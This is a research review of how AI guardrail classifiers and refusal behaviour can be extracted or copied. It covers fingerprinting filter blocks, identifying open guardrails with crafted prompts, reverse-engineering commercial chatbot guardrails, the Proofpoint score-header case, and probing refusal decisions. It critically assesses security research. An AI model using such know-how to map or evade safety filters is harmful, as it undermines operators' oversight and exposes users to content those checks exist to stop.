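On both datasets, copies trained with MixMatch on 250 queries outperformed copies trained without it on 4,000. This weakens any defence that relies on a query limit, because the copier can use unlabelled data without making more queries. However, the setting favoured the copier, because the unlabelled pictures were the target's own training pictures. An outsider copying a private filter would have to use other text.

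A copy with 94% fidelity can also miss many of its target's mistakes, which matters if the copier wants to reproduce them. The CIFAR-10 target was wrong on 4.25% of the test pictures. The copy trained with 4,000 queries was right on 93.29% and agreed with the target on 93.99%. The difference of 0.70 points equals the share of pictures on which the copy repeated a mistake of the target, minus the share on which it corrected one. Those two shares can't add up to more than 4.25 points, so the copy repeated the target's mistakes on at most about 2.5% of the pictures. That is no more than 58% of the target's mistakes, and it could be as low as 16%.

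### Why two copies of one target disagree

Training a neural network involves chance. The weights usually start at random values, the examples arrive in random order, and a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. If a copier trains two copies on the same answers from the target and they disagree about an input, then those answers did not determine the input's label, and at least one copy must differ from a two-label target on that input.

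Jagielski and colleagues looked for a limit on how closely a learned copy can match its target. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, the copy and target could differ in their starting weights, the order of their training examples and the processor's rounding, and they agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures. When the researchers gave both models the same starting weights and example order, so that only the rounding differed, agreement on ordinary pictures rose only to 93.7%. It rose by 6.5 points to 73.6% on adversarial examples, and by 5.5 points to 65.7% on random noise.

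Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even a copier with the target's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity. I think this holds for their experiment but not as a general ceiling. Their own copies reached 97.6% on SVHN, so the limit varies with the task. The copier in the Fashion-MNIST test also worked from a fixed set of pictures. Someone querying a live filter can choose inputs on which two copies disagree, and each answer removes some of the uncertainty. In a preliminary test, they raised fidelity on the same pictures from 95% to 96.5% by also matching how the target's output changes with its input, although this needs more access than an API normally gives.

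The pattern of disagreements does seem general. Fidelity was easiest to achieve on the most typical members of each class, which suggests that chance matters most for unusual inputs. Jagielski and colleagues also cite a related theoretical result: the number of examples needed to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with its depth for a broad family of learning methods, including ordinary gradient training. Trained networks are much more regular than random ones, so this result describes a worst case.

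The target's verdicts can also vary by chance if it generates them as text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* records one set of the target's answers for each budget and reuses it for every attack that doesn't need live interaction. This makes the comparison between attacks fair, but the target's consistency with itself still limits how reliably a copy can match it.

### Copies of language models used as judges

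Copying a judge, a language model instructed to grade text, is the closest controlled comparison to copying a guardrail model. Both read a text and return a verdict, though a guardrail model's verdict concerns safety rather than quality. Sun and colleagues copied four judges: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In their main experiments, the copies were small models with between one and two billion parameters.

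In pointwise judging, the judges gave one answer a whole-number grade from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging they picked the better of two answers or declared a tie, and in listwise judging they ranked three. The copier asked only for pointwise grades and used them to make training examples for all three tasks. If one answer has a 7 and another has a 4, the first wins the pair, and sorting three grades gives a ranking.

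The questions came from two public collections, Alpaca and GPT4All, and the answers from a pool of 25 language models. The budget for GPT-5.4 was 600 queries, enough to grade three answers to each of 200 questions. The attack chose questions that differed in meaning from earlier ones, that produced uncertain judgments from the copy, or for which the length or order of the answers seemed to affect those judgments. For a copy with 1.7 billion parameters, the whole process took a little over an hour on one server.

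| Target (GPT4All questions) | Same grade | Within one grade | Same verdict on a pair | Same ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.7% |

Sun and colleagues report a pointwise accuracy of 73.3% for their best copy, counting a grade as correct if it is within one point of the target's. The same copy gave exactly the same grade as the target 54.0% of the time.

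The 87% result on pairs was limited partly by the judges' own inconsistency. Sun and colleagues compared the verdicts implied by a judge's grades with the verdicts it gave when asked about pairs directly, and the two matched 88.7% of the time on average. A copy that learned the grades perfectly would therefore still miss about one pair in nine. The copies of DeepSeek and Qwen came close to this limit, while the copy of GPT-5.4 was further from it.

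Much of this didn't depend on the attack's special features. A plain version, which used random questions and trained on the replies, came within 4 to 6 points of the full method's agreement on pairs for every target in the table except GPT-5.4, where it reached only 42.3%. Querying just 0.5% of the candidate questions was enough for a rough copy, with agreement on more than 70% of pairs and about half the grades within one point of the target's.

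Larger copies matched their targets more closely. On the Alpaca questions, increasing the copy's size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters raised exact agreement from 30.0% to 49.8%, agreement on pairs from 80.4% to 90.4%, and agreement on rankings from 52.5% to 77.7%. Most of the improvement on pairs occurred by 4 billion parameters. Exact agreement was no higher at 32 billion than at 14 billion, so the copy's size was probably no longer limiting it.

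Explanations may also help a copier. When GPT-5.4 gave its reasoning along with each grade, the 1.7-billion-parameter copy's agreement on pairs was 87.7% on Alpaca, compared with 77.1% without the reasoning. Exact grades didn't improve. The comparison is slightly flawed because a third model wrote the reasoning for the pairs and rankings. Still, operators of guardrails that explain their verdicts have some reason to ask how much the explanations reveal.

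A guardrail's yes/no verdict is coarser than a judge's grade, so it should be easier to match. The copies in the table were off by 1.2 to 1.6 grades on average. If an operator blocked everything that a judge graded 5 or below, an error of that size would rarely change the verdict on a text that the target grades 9, but often would on one that it grades 5 or 6. Yes/no fidelity would probably be well above 54%, with the errors concentrated near the threshold.

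The judges were also easier targets than a deployed filter because the copier knew the grading criteria, since Sun and colleagues wrote the judges' instructions themselves. The operator of a commercial guardrail may publish only a summary of its policy, or nothing.

### Guardrail models distilled in the open

Developers also copy guardrail models to get versions small enough for a phone. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled Llama Guard 3, an openly available guardrail model with 8 billion parameters, into a DeBERTa model with 435 million. Unlike an outside copier, they had unlimited queries, the target's exact scores, and a large public training set with safety labels. They added 100,000 synthetic harmful prompts to this set, paired each with a harmful answer, a refusal and no answer, and had Llama Guard 3 label every combination. This produced 300,000 labels for the synthetic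 data alone.

These experiments used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The reference labels came from the benchmarks, not from Llama Guard 3, so the scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity to that model.

| Benchmark | F1, Llama Guard 3 | F1, small copy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 |
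| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.736 |

On average, the copy scored slightly higher than its teacher with about 5% of the parameters. A smaller copy with 184 million parameters matched the teacher's average, but one with 71 million averaged only 0.644.

The table suggests that the copy often makes different decisions from its target. A perfectly faithful copy would have the same F1 score as its target on every benchmark. Here the copy is clearly worse on one and clearly better on two, so the models must disagree about a fair number of texts. This is to be expected, because the training loss rewarded agreement with both Llama Guard 3 and the public dataset's own labels, and the copy had to compromise wherever the two conflicted. Someone who wanted a faithful copy would leave the dataset's labels out of the loss.

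One of their tests comes closer to measuring fidelity. Lee and colleagues trained a prompt generator to find prompts whose answers the small copy would rate as harmful, then scored the results with Llama Guard 3. The copy's average score was 0.83 and Llama Guard 3's was 0.82. When they repeated this with two older hate-speech classifiers in place of the copy, those classifiers gave an average of 0.84 and Llama Guard 3 gave 0.00. So the copy had learned something specific to how its target rates harm, and the two still agreed after a search that might have exploited the copy's quirks. The test shows that Llama Guard 3 tends to rate as harmful what the copy rates as harmful, but not how often it rates as safe what the copy rates as safe, which someone looking for gaps would need to know.

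Lee and colleagues also varied how much of the teacher's score they used to train the copy, and plain yes/no labels worked best. In theory, though, access to the score gives a roughly tenfold advantage for linear classifiers. Hiding the score may not help an operator when the copy is trained on hundreds of thousands of labels. With only a few hundred queries, the score could still matter because each answer has to provide more information.

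### The missing experiment on an open guardrail

A brief search found no published experiment that copies an open guardrail model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, using a limited number of queries and measures how often the copy's labels match the original's. The attack on commercial chatbots used both models, but only to score the copies' answers.

The gap matters because testing an open-weight target would remove most of the doubts about results from a commercial one. A researcher who has the weights can tell the classifier's blocks from the chatbot's own refusals, knows the model did not change during the experiment, and can compute the target's score for every test prompt. The researcher can therefore report all three parts of a fidelity figure, including agreement near the threshold.

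Such an experiment would need two comparisons to be informative. One is with a model of the same size trained on public safety labels without querying the target, since the ImageNet result shows how much two models can agree without any queries. The other is with a second copy trained on the same answers with a different random seed, to show how much of the remaining disagreement is chance. The experiment would also have to cover a wide range of query counts. The judge experiments used hundreds of queries and the open distillation used hundreds of thousands, and nobody appears to have measured how many queries within that range make a guardrail's decisions near the threshold predictable.

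A first measurement of how closely a copy matches its target would require no new training. Lee and colleagues have released their small model, and the weights of Llama Guard 3 are public, so anyone with a graphics processor could run both on the same prompts and count the disagreements. Because the small model was trained for accuracy, the result would probably understate how closely a model trained to match Llama Guard 3 could do so with the same 300,000 labels.

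## How much has been recovered from deployed filters?

Outsiders can learn a lot about a deployed filter, but there is little evidence that anyone has copied the decisions of a current one. In published tests, researchers with no inside access could tell whether a chatbot had a guardrail and which refusals came from it. If the guardrail was a known open model, they could also tell which one. The most ambitious attempt at a full copy, which targeted ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, did not measure the filters' decisions. The clearest case of a copied commercial filter dates from 2019 and involved a spam filter.

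### Did the filter refuse, or the model?

If a system doesn't label its blocks, someone trying to copy the filter has to work out whether the filter or the model refused. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) tested whether someone who knows nothing about a system can tell which one refused.

Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), the security company's summary of its study with Lancaster University, describes a method that compares a system's replies to harmless prompts with its replies to prompts that a guardrail is likely to stop. The method looks at the web response's status codes and headers, the wording, and the timing. A guardrail may return an error code, repeat one fixed sentence, or answer unusually fast because the language model never ran. The method runs a statistical test on each feature and checks that any difference goes in the direction a block would produce.

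The researchers built 162 test systems, one for each combination of nine guardrails, six ways of reporting a block and three language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each run used 40 prompts: ten harmless prompts, ten toxic texts, ten jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training) and ten prompt injections (text that tries to override an application's instructions).

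The method detected the guardrail in all 162 protected systems and reported none in the unprotected ones. A simpler method using only the technical signals detected 67%, because some ways of reporting a block leave those signals unchanged. A language model that judged the replies by their text detected 86%, but it also reported a guardrail in a third of the unprotected systems.

The detection rate is stronger evidence than the absence of false alarms. If the unprotected systems were just the three language models, there were only three chances for a false alarm.

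After the method finds a guardrail, it records the combination of signals that accompanies a block and uses this fingerprint to sort later refusals, which is more useful to a copier than the detection itself. On 100 new prompts, the fingerprints separated blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%, and they made no errors for five of the nine guardrails. If 50 of 100 refusals were blocks, an F1 of 98% could mean one missed block and one model refusal mistaken for a block. A copier could tolerate that many wrong labels unless the errors all fell on the same kind of prompt.

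The researchers also used the method to infer which kinds of content each guardrail covers, and the results broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. With 30 attack prompts, an outsider can therefore learn roughly what the policy covers, but not where the boundary lies within a category.

How well this carries over to another product depends on how that product reports a block. A fixed sentence or a special header is easy to recognize. If an operator had a language model write a new refusal for each blocked prompt, timing might be the only signal left, and Mindgard found timing less reliable. An unprotected model also tends to answer a bad prompt briefly, which looks like a block.

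### The filter's own share of the refusals

Mistaking the model's refusals for the filter's can ruin a copy of the filter. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a protected system's refusals come from the guardrail. In their main experiment, they placed WildGuard, an open text-only guardrail model, in front of two open models that accept text and images.

The two kinds of refusal were easy to separate because the researchers ran the system themselves. A blocked prompt never reached the model, and the guardrail always replied with the same sentence, so they counted blocks by searching for that exact sentence. A language model then counted the refusals among the remaining replies. The guardrail's share is

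share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals).

With the same guardrail, models and set of harmful requests, the share ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what input the guardrail received.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
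| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% figure arises when evaluators give the guardrail the original benchmark request instead of the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues found released evaluation code that makes this mistake easy. It can't happen in a deployed system, where the guardrail receives only the disguised request. Someone copying a live system faces the conditions in the first two rows.

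In one combination of filter and model, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 prompts and the model refused another 34. Someone copying the filter who recorded every refusal as a block would have 62 blocks in the training data, 34 of them wrong. A copy that reproduced these labels perfectly would agree with the filter on all 28 prompts that the filter blocked, but on only 38 of the 72 (53%) that it allowed. Its overall fidelity would be 66%.

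Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests as images to two systems built on the same model, one with a text-only guardrail and one with a guardrail that also reads images. The text-only guardrail produced none of its system's 91 refusals, while the guardrail that reads images produced 99 of its system's 100. Judged by total refusals, the two systems looked almost equally safe.

The two text-only guardrails in the study also blocked none of 200 harmless image inputs, so a copy that allows everything matches them exactly on this kind of input. A copier who treated the system's refusals as guardrail blocks would have trained the copy to block 91 of those 100 harmful requests.

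A guardrail may be needed even if its share is low. It may also have prevented little harm despite a high share, because the model might have refused the blocked prompts anyway. For extraction, though, it matters which component acted. Zhang and colleagues point out that an operator can get the split simply by counting a sentence it wrote itself, while an outsider needs a method like Hackett and Garraghan's.

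The exact percentages come from one guardrail, two models and two kinds of disguise, so they won't carry over to other systems. The pattern is better supported, because the researchers registered their predictions and then confirmed them on 20 further combinations.

### Which guardrail is in use?

If an operator uses a public guardrail model, a copier who can identify it doesn't need to train anything. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AP-Test, which identifies a guardrail by the mistakes particular to it.

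For each candidate guardrail, the researchers prepared 50 simple, harmless questions, each with an added string of text. An optimisation program chose the strings so that the candidate would wrongly flag the text as unsafe while other safety filters would accept it. If a system refuses these prompts about as often as the candidate does on its own, the system probably contains the candidate. The match score is

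MS = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ,

where r is the share of the prompts that the system refuses and r_t is the share that the candidate refuses when queried directly. With λ = 2 and a match declared above 0.5, the system has to refuse at least 71% as often as the candidate.

The candidates were WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard. For each of two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the researchers built eleven systems, one without a guardrail and ten with different ones. AP-Test was right about all 22 systems, and about all 36 in a further test that combined guardrails on the input and the output. On the prompts made for WildGuard, the Llama 3.1 system that used WildGuard to check inputs scored 1.00, and no other system scored above 0.05.

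Most of this precision comes from choosing text that other filters accept. When the researchers dropped that requirement, WildGuard refused 86% of the prompts made for Llama Guard 3, while Llama Guard 3 refused 98%. The match score would then be (0.86 / 0.98)², or about 0.77, and the test would have identified the wrong guardrail.

The margin was also smaller when the guardrail checked the model's answers, because the prepared text had to pass through the language model first. A system with Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44 on the prompts made for Llama Guard 2, not far below the cut-off.

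The test also detects guardrails derived from the one it targets. Two guardrails from the Aegis series, which were made by training Llama Guard further, scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the prompts made for Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues count this as a success because they aimed to detect a guardrail or anything derived from it. Such a match is less useful to someone trying to copy the guardrail. The parent model would be a good starting point, but the further training has moved the decision boundary by an unknown amount.

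When the operator uses a public model unchanged, a copier who identifies the model has in effect extracted the filter. The copier can download the model and run it without a query limit, and its labels will match the filter's as long as the version, the threshold and any written policy are the same. A few dozen queries per candidate model then achieve more than the thousands of training labels the copier would otherwise need. Operators may often use public models this way, as Yang and colleagues cite more than 335,000 downloads of Llama Guard 3 in March 2025.

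AP-Test can recognise only guardrails that are on the copier's list and whose weights are public. Yang and colleagues excluded rule-based filters and describe identifying a proprietary guardrail as a harder, separate problem. The test would therefore not help identify Anthropic's private classifiers.

### An attack on three commercial chatbots

An outsider who wants to copy a private filter has to learn from the system's replies. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* reports copying the filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 this way for less than $85 in API fees.

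The researchers made the copy by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, using a LoRA adapter. The copy wrote replies to prompts instead of classifying them. The researchers trained it on two collections, one of 3,600 jailbreak prompts and one of 4,200 prompt-injection prompts, and kept another 400 jailbreak prompts and 800 prompt-injection prompts for testing.

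The attack follows the usual loop of querying and training, with grades in place of labels:

1. The copy writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. The commercial chatbot grades each reply on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely, adjusts the copy.
4. The copy writes new prompts by combining or varying those on which its replies differed most from the chatbot's, and these join the training set.

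A simpler variant trained the copy directly on the chatbot's own replies, and in most comparisons it did worse.

The main weakness is that the grades in step 2 come from the chatbot, which applies a rubric the researchers wrote. The chatbot first uses a list of nine categories to decide whether the prompt is harmful. If so, a reply earns up to three points for declining and up to three more for resembling the safe reply the chatbot would itself give. The grades therefore reflect how the chatbot judges replies under the researchers' rubric, and they don't show what a separate filter would have blocked.

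The paper defines guardrails to include both external filters and safety behaviour built into the model, so the researchers had no need to separate them. As a result, the experiment does not show that an external filter acted on any query. If a filter had blocked a grading request, the reply would have contained no grade, and the published algorithm has no step for that case.

The rubric also gives no safety points to a reply that complies with a harmful request, even if the commercial chatbot would have complied too. The copy therefore learns to refuse some harmful requests that its target lets through, which makes it less useful for reconnaissance.

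### The rule matching rate

The paper's headline figure, a rule matching rate above 0.92, comes from a multiple-choice test about values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, with one correct answer per question. F1 scores on the test ranged from 0.93 for the copy of DeepSeek to 0.95 for the copy of ChatGPT after training on jailbreak prompts.

This figure isn't based on any decisions to block or allow a prompt. A filter's policy might reflect the same values as the chatbot's answers to ethical questions, but two filters with the same values can still block different chemistry questions.

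Even as a measure of shared values, the rate is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the same Llama model's score before this training. Meta had already trained that model to behave safely, and it may well have agreed with ChatGPT on most questions of ethics. The queries may have added as little as they did in the ImageNet experiment, or much more.

### How safe were the copies' replies?

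Another measure better reflects how a filter behaves. The researchers gave the test prompts to each chatbot and each copy, then used Llama Guard to score the replies for toxicity. A copy that declined the same prompts as its target should have had a similar score. The last column below gives the share of the gap between the best earlier attack and the target that the new attack closed.

| Test prompts | Target | Copy | Best earlier attack | Gap closed |
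|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.254 | 23% |
| Jailbreak, DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.285 | 5% |
| Jailbreak, Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.287 | −3% |
| Injection, ChatGPT | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.263 | 44% |
| Injection, DeepSeek | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.261 | 20% |
| Injection, Qwen3 | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.264 | 22% |

On jailbreak prompts, the copy of ChatGPT improved on the best earlier attack, but its replies were still eight times as toxic as ChatGPT's own by this measure. The copy of DeepSeek hardly improved on earlier attacks. The copy of Qwen3 did slightly worse than the best of them, although the paper's text claims the lowest toxicity on all three systems. The results for prompt injection are better, partly because the targets themselves did worse there, so the copies had a lower standard to match.

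Similar averages wouldn't prove that a copy was faithful. If two chatbots each gave harmful replies to 10 of 100 prompts, with no overlap, their average toxicity could be identical even though they disagreed on 20 prompts.

GPT-4o also scored the replies for toxicity, and all three copies scored slightly lower than their targets on the injection prompts. With ChatGPT as the target, the copy scored 0.470 and the target 0.528. A perfect copy would have matched its target's score. The lower scores are consistent with a rubric that rewards the copy for declining regardless of what the target does.

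The paper also reports that the copies distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy. These figures compare the copies' outputs with the labels in the test collections, so they measure task accuracy, not fidelity. The figures for the copy of ChatGPT on jailbreak prompts are consistent with a test set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, in which the copy flagged 170 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones.

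That is a false-alarm rate of 5%, whereas Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of harmless conversations. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because harmless prompts in a collection of attacks may be harder to classify than ordinary ones. Still, a copy that flags harmless text this often would poorly predict the decisions of a filter calibrated to flag so little of it.

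Much of the copies' skill may have been present in the Llama model before it was trained on the queries. A copy of ChatGPT trained on injection prompts classified 90% of the injection test prompts correctly, and one trained on jailbreaks classified 86% of the same prompts correctly. The Llama model could probably already recognize harmful text in general, which would explain why changing the training prompts made so little difference. Testing the model before this training would have settled the question.

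### Does the learning-progress formula fit?

The evidence that a few hundred rounds of training are enough rests on a quantity that the paper calls learning progress. With T for the average toxicity score, the printed formula is

LP = (T_target − T_base) / (T_copy − T_base),

where T_base is presumably the score of the Llama model before training. The paper reports that this rose from 0.73 after 120 rounds to 1.0 after 600, for the copy of ChatGPT trained on injection prompts and scored by GPT.

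The printed formula gives different results. Suppose the untrained model scores 0.30 and the target 0.10. A copy halfway to the target, at 0.20, would have LP = (−0.20) / (−0.10) = 2. As the copy approaches the target, LP falls towards 1. LP could be 0.73 only if the copy's replies were already less toxic than ChatGPT's, and the later rise to 1.0 would then mean that training made them more toxic.

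The printed formula probably swaps the numerator and denominator. Inverting the printed formula gives 0.5 for the copy in the example and a value that rises to 1 when the copy reaches its target, which matches the reported trend.

The final value of 1.0 still doesn't fit. For this combination, GPT-4o gave toxicity scores of 0.528 to ChatGPT and 0.470 to the copy. If the untrained model scored between 0.528 and 1, the printed formula gives at most 0.89 and the inverted one at least 1.12. Neither gives 1.0 unless the researchers capped the measure at 1 or took the value from a different run.

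Progress was also greatest by the GPT scores and smaller by the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma scores. The paper concludes that the outside models are stricter judges. Another explanation, at least for the copy of ChatGPT, is that a copy trained on one chatbot's grades learns to score well with that chatbot and closely related models.

### What the $85 bought

The study does show that an outsider can use a commercial chatbot as a cheap grader to change how an open model responds to attacks. In most comparisons, the resulting replies were less toxic than those from earlier extraction methods. This might be useful to a company that wanted a reasonable safety layer without developing its own, so the result is some evidence about theft.

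It is much weaker evidence about reconnaissance. To show that someone had copied a filter, an experiment would have to attribute each refusal in the test to the filter or the model, and compare the copy's verdict with the filter's on the same prompts. Hackett and Garraghan's fingerprinting method could attribute the refusals, since it needs no cooperation from the operator. The untrained Llama model would be the baseline. This seems feasible on a similar budget, since the test prompts and chatbot access were already in place for the paper.

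### Scores left in email headers

Attribution is not a problem in an older case, because the filter itself supplied the scores. At the DerbyCon security conference in 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented an attack on the email filter of Proofpoint, a security company. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes collecting sets of emails with the filter's scores and training a copy on them. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as affecting Proofpoint Email Protection up to September 2019. It warns that attackers could use the copy to write malicious emails that score well and get delivered.

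Proofpoint's spam scores reached outsiders by accident. Its filter added a header with details of the scoring to each message before passing it to the customer's own mail server. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that some of those servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the header still attached. The sender then had both the text and the filter's score for it.

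This mattered because spammers normally get very little feedback. Their mail may go to a junk folder without notice, which gives them even less information than label-only access would. The headers immediately gave them score access.

When senders can see scores, they can learn from every message, including those far from the threshold. According to AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter gave each word a numerical score and treated an email as spam if the total was too low. Suppose a message scores 60 and the same message without one word scores 66. If the scores simply add up, that word lowers the total by 6 points. If both messages were delivered, a sender who saw only the outcome would learn nothing from comparing them. Someone with enough scored messages can estimate the weights of many words together, as in the equation-solving attack on a linear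 classifier, and then use those weights as a copy of the filter to test new drafts without sending them.

Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity, and disputed how useful the copy was. It said the score the copy imitated was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it played no part in detecting malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint said a copy trained on old scores would not work against that engine.

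Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, and its advisory reports no test of these claims. Its point about the intermediate score is reasonable, though, since a copy of one stage of a cascade has the same limitation. Neither NIST's entry nor Pearce and Landers' description states how often the copy agreed with the filter, so the case shows that the filter could be copied but not how accurately.

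Customers used the header containing the scores mainly to see the results in other software, and Proofpoint told them they could remove the header without making the product less effective.

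## Can the refusal decision inside a chatbot's own model be extracted as a classifier?

Someone who holds the weights of a chat model can train a small classifier that predicts most of its refusals from the model's early layers. It is less certain that this classifier copies the model's own decision, because early layers reveal whether a prompt is harmful even if the model doesn't act on that information there. Someone without the weights has to train a copy to imitate the model's replies, and the copy may match its answers but not its refusals.

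### The hypothesis of an embedded classifier

*Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that safety training embeds a classifier in a language model, which sorts prompts into those to refuse and those to answer. The argument is that because refusals tend to open with one of a few stock phrases, the first token of the reply is enough to tell a refusal from an answer. A transformer computes that token from a single vector, the last layer's output at the last position of the prompt, so the decision must be readable from that vector.

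Each layer revises the vectors it receives from the previous layer. The information that determines a refusal could therefore be present well before the last layer, with the remaining layers only turning it into words.

To see where this happens, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured how clearly each layer separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. They used the silhouette score, which for a prompt i is

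s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

where a(i) is the average distance from the prompt's vector to the others in its own group, and b(i) is the average distance to those in the other group. A prompt with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap, and by convention an average above 0.25 is weak separation and one above 0.5 is reasonable.

In all five models they tested, the score peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell. They take this as a sign that the classifier ends before the last layer, and suggest that later layers add information about other tasks.

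That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the peak as evidence. The silhouette score counts differences in every direction equally. If later layers add large differences in topic or wording, distances within each group grow and the score drops, even if the two groups are still as far apart along the direction that separates them. The peak therefore shows where safety is most prominent among the differences between prompts, which may not be the layer that determines whether the model refuses.

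### Training a head on the first layers

The extraction itself takes four steps.

1. Run the whole model on a set of prompts, and have a separate small model label each reply as a refusal or an answer.
2. Keep the first few layers of the model and discard the rest.
3. Train a classification head on the vector that the last remaining layer produces at the end of the prompt. The head computes C(h) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector and σ is the sigmoid function. Its training labels are the model's own decisions from step 1, including the mistaken ones.
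4. Measure agreement with the full model on prompts held out from training.

The layers stay frozen, so training adjusts only 4,097 numbers for Llama 2, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. The result has the same form as a linear probe.

The five models were Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Granite 3.1 and two generations of Gemma, all with open weights and between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The first dataset combined the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench with 520 harmless rewrites that the researchers added. For instance, they turned a request for a script that exploits software flaws into a request for one that finds and fixes them. The second dataset was a sample of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to reveal models that refuse too much.

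The copies reached an F1 score above 0.8 with as little as 20% of a model's layers, measured against the model's own decisions. They needed more layers when the test prompts came from the other dataset. When trained on AdvBench, the copy of the first Gemma model reached 0.9 with about 20% of the layers on AdvBench prompts, but needed about 50% on OR-Bench prompts. Adversarial prompts that worked on a copy often worked on the full model, and vice versa, but the researchers concluded from these transfer tests that copies using less than half of a model don't represent its safety classifier well.

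A person with the weights could also run the model on a prompt to see whether it refuses. The copy takes less compute to run and returns a graded score, but it reveals no decision that this person could not already observe. The method also does not work on a model whose weights are private.

### How much does an F1 of 80% prove?

A classifier based only on whether each prompt was harmful would already match these models' refusal decisions most of the time. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report how often each model refused harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows two baselines calculated from those rates for OR-Bench.

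| Model | Prompts refused (of 1,000) | F1 of the dataset's harm labels | F1 of refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 485 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 | 596 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Granite 3.1 | 537 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 | 707 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 | 566 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

A classifier that identified harmful prompts perfectly, built without access to these models, would score an F1 of at least 0.83 against each model's refusals, and at least 0.93 on AdvBench. For Llama 2, which refused 208 of the 500 harmless prompts, a copy that refused everything would also score 0.83. An F1 just above 0.80 is therefore no evidence that a copy has learned anything specific to its target.

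Llama 2's decision differs from the harm label on 209 OR-Bench prompts, of which it refused 208 harmless ones and answered one harmful one. The head's agreement with Llama 2 on these prompts would show whether the head had learned the model's rule or a general notion of harm, but an F1 score over the whole dataset mixes them with the other 791.

### Is the information only readable, or does the model use it?

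Simple classifiers can pick out harmful prompts from a model's early layers, even if the model never had safety training. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained such classifiers on the hidden states (the vectors inside the network) of models from five families. After the first few layers, the classifiers separated malicious from normal prompts with more than 95% accuracy. They did about as well on base models as on the chat models made from them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to recognise harmful requests during pretraining, and that safety training connects this recognition to refusal in the middle layers.

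As a control for the extraction experiment, a researcher could therefore train the same kind of head on the first layers of the base version of Llama 2 to predict the chat version's refusals. If agreement hardly dropped, the information the head uses in those layers didn't come from safety training.

The head may be responding to wording rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts rely on trigger words and instruction phrasing. Simple methods based on short word sequences did comparably well, and the probes did poorly on data unlike their training data. The rewritten AdvBench prompts keep the structure of the originals, which removes some of these clues, but a word like "exploit" could still reveal the label. Reliance on such clues would also explain why the copies needed more layers on the dataset they hadn't trained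 on.

Many probe experiments can't show whether a probe detects harm or refusal. The probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reads a model's intention to refuse with high accuracy, but its training examples were harmless prompts and harmful prompts that the model refused, so it could do well by detecting harm alone. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, report F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% for probes on Llama 3.1, but they measured these against the harm labels in three datasets, not the model's refusals.

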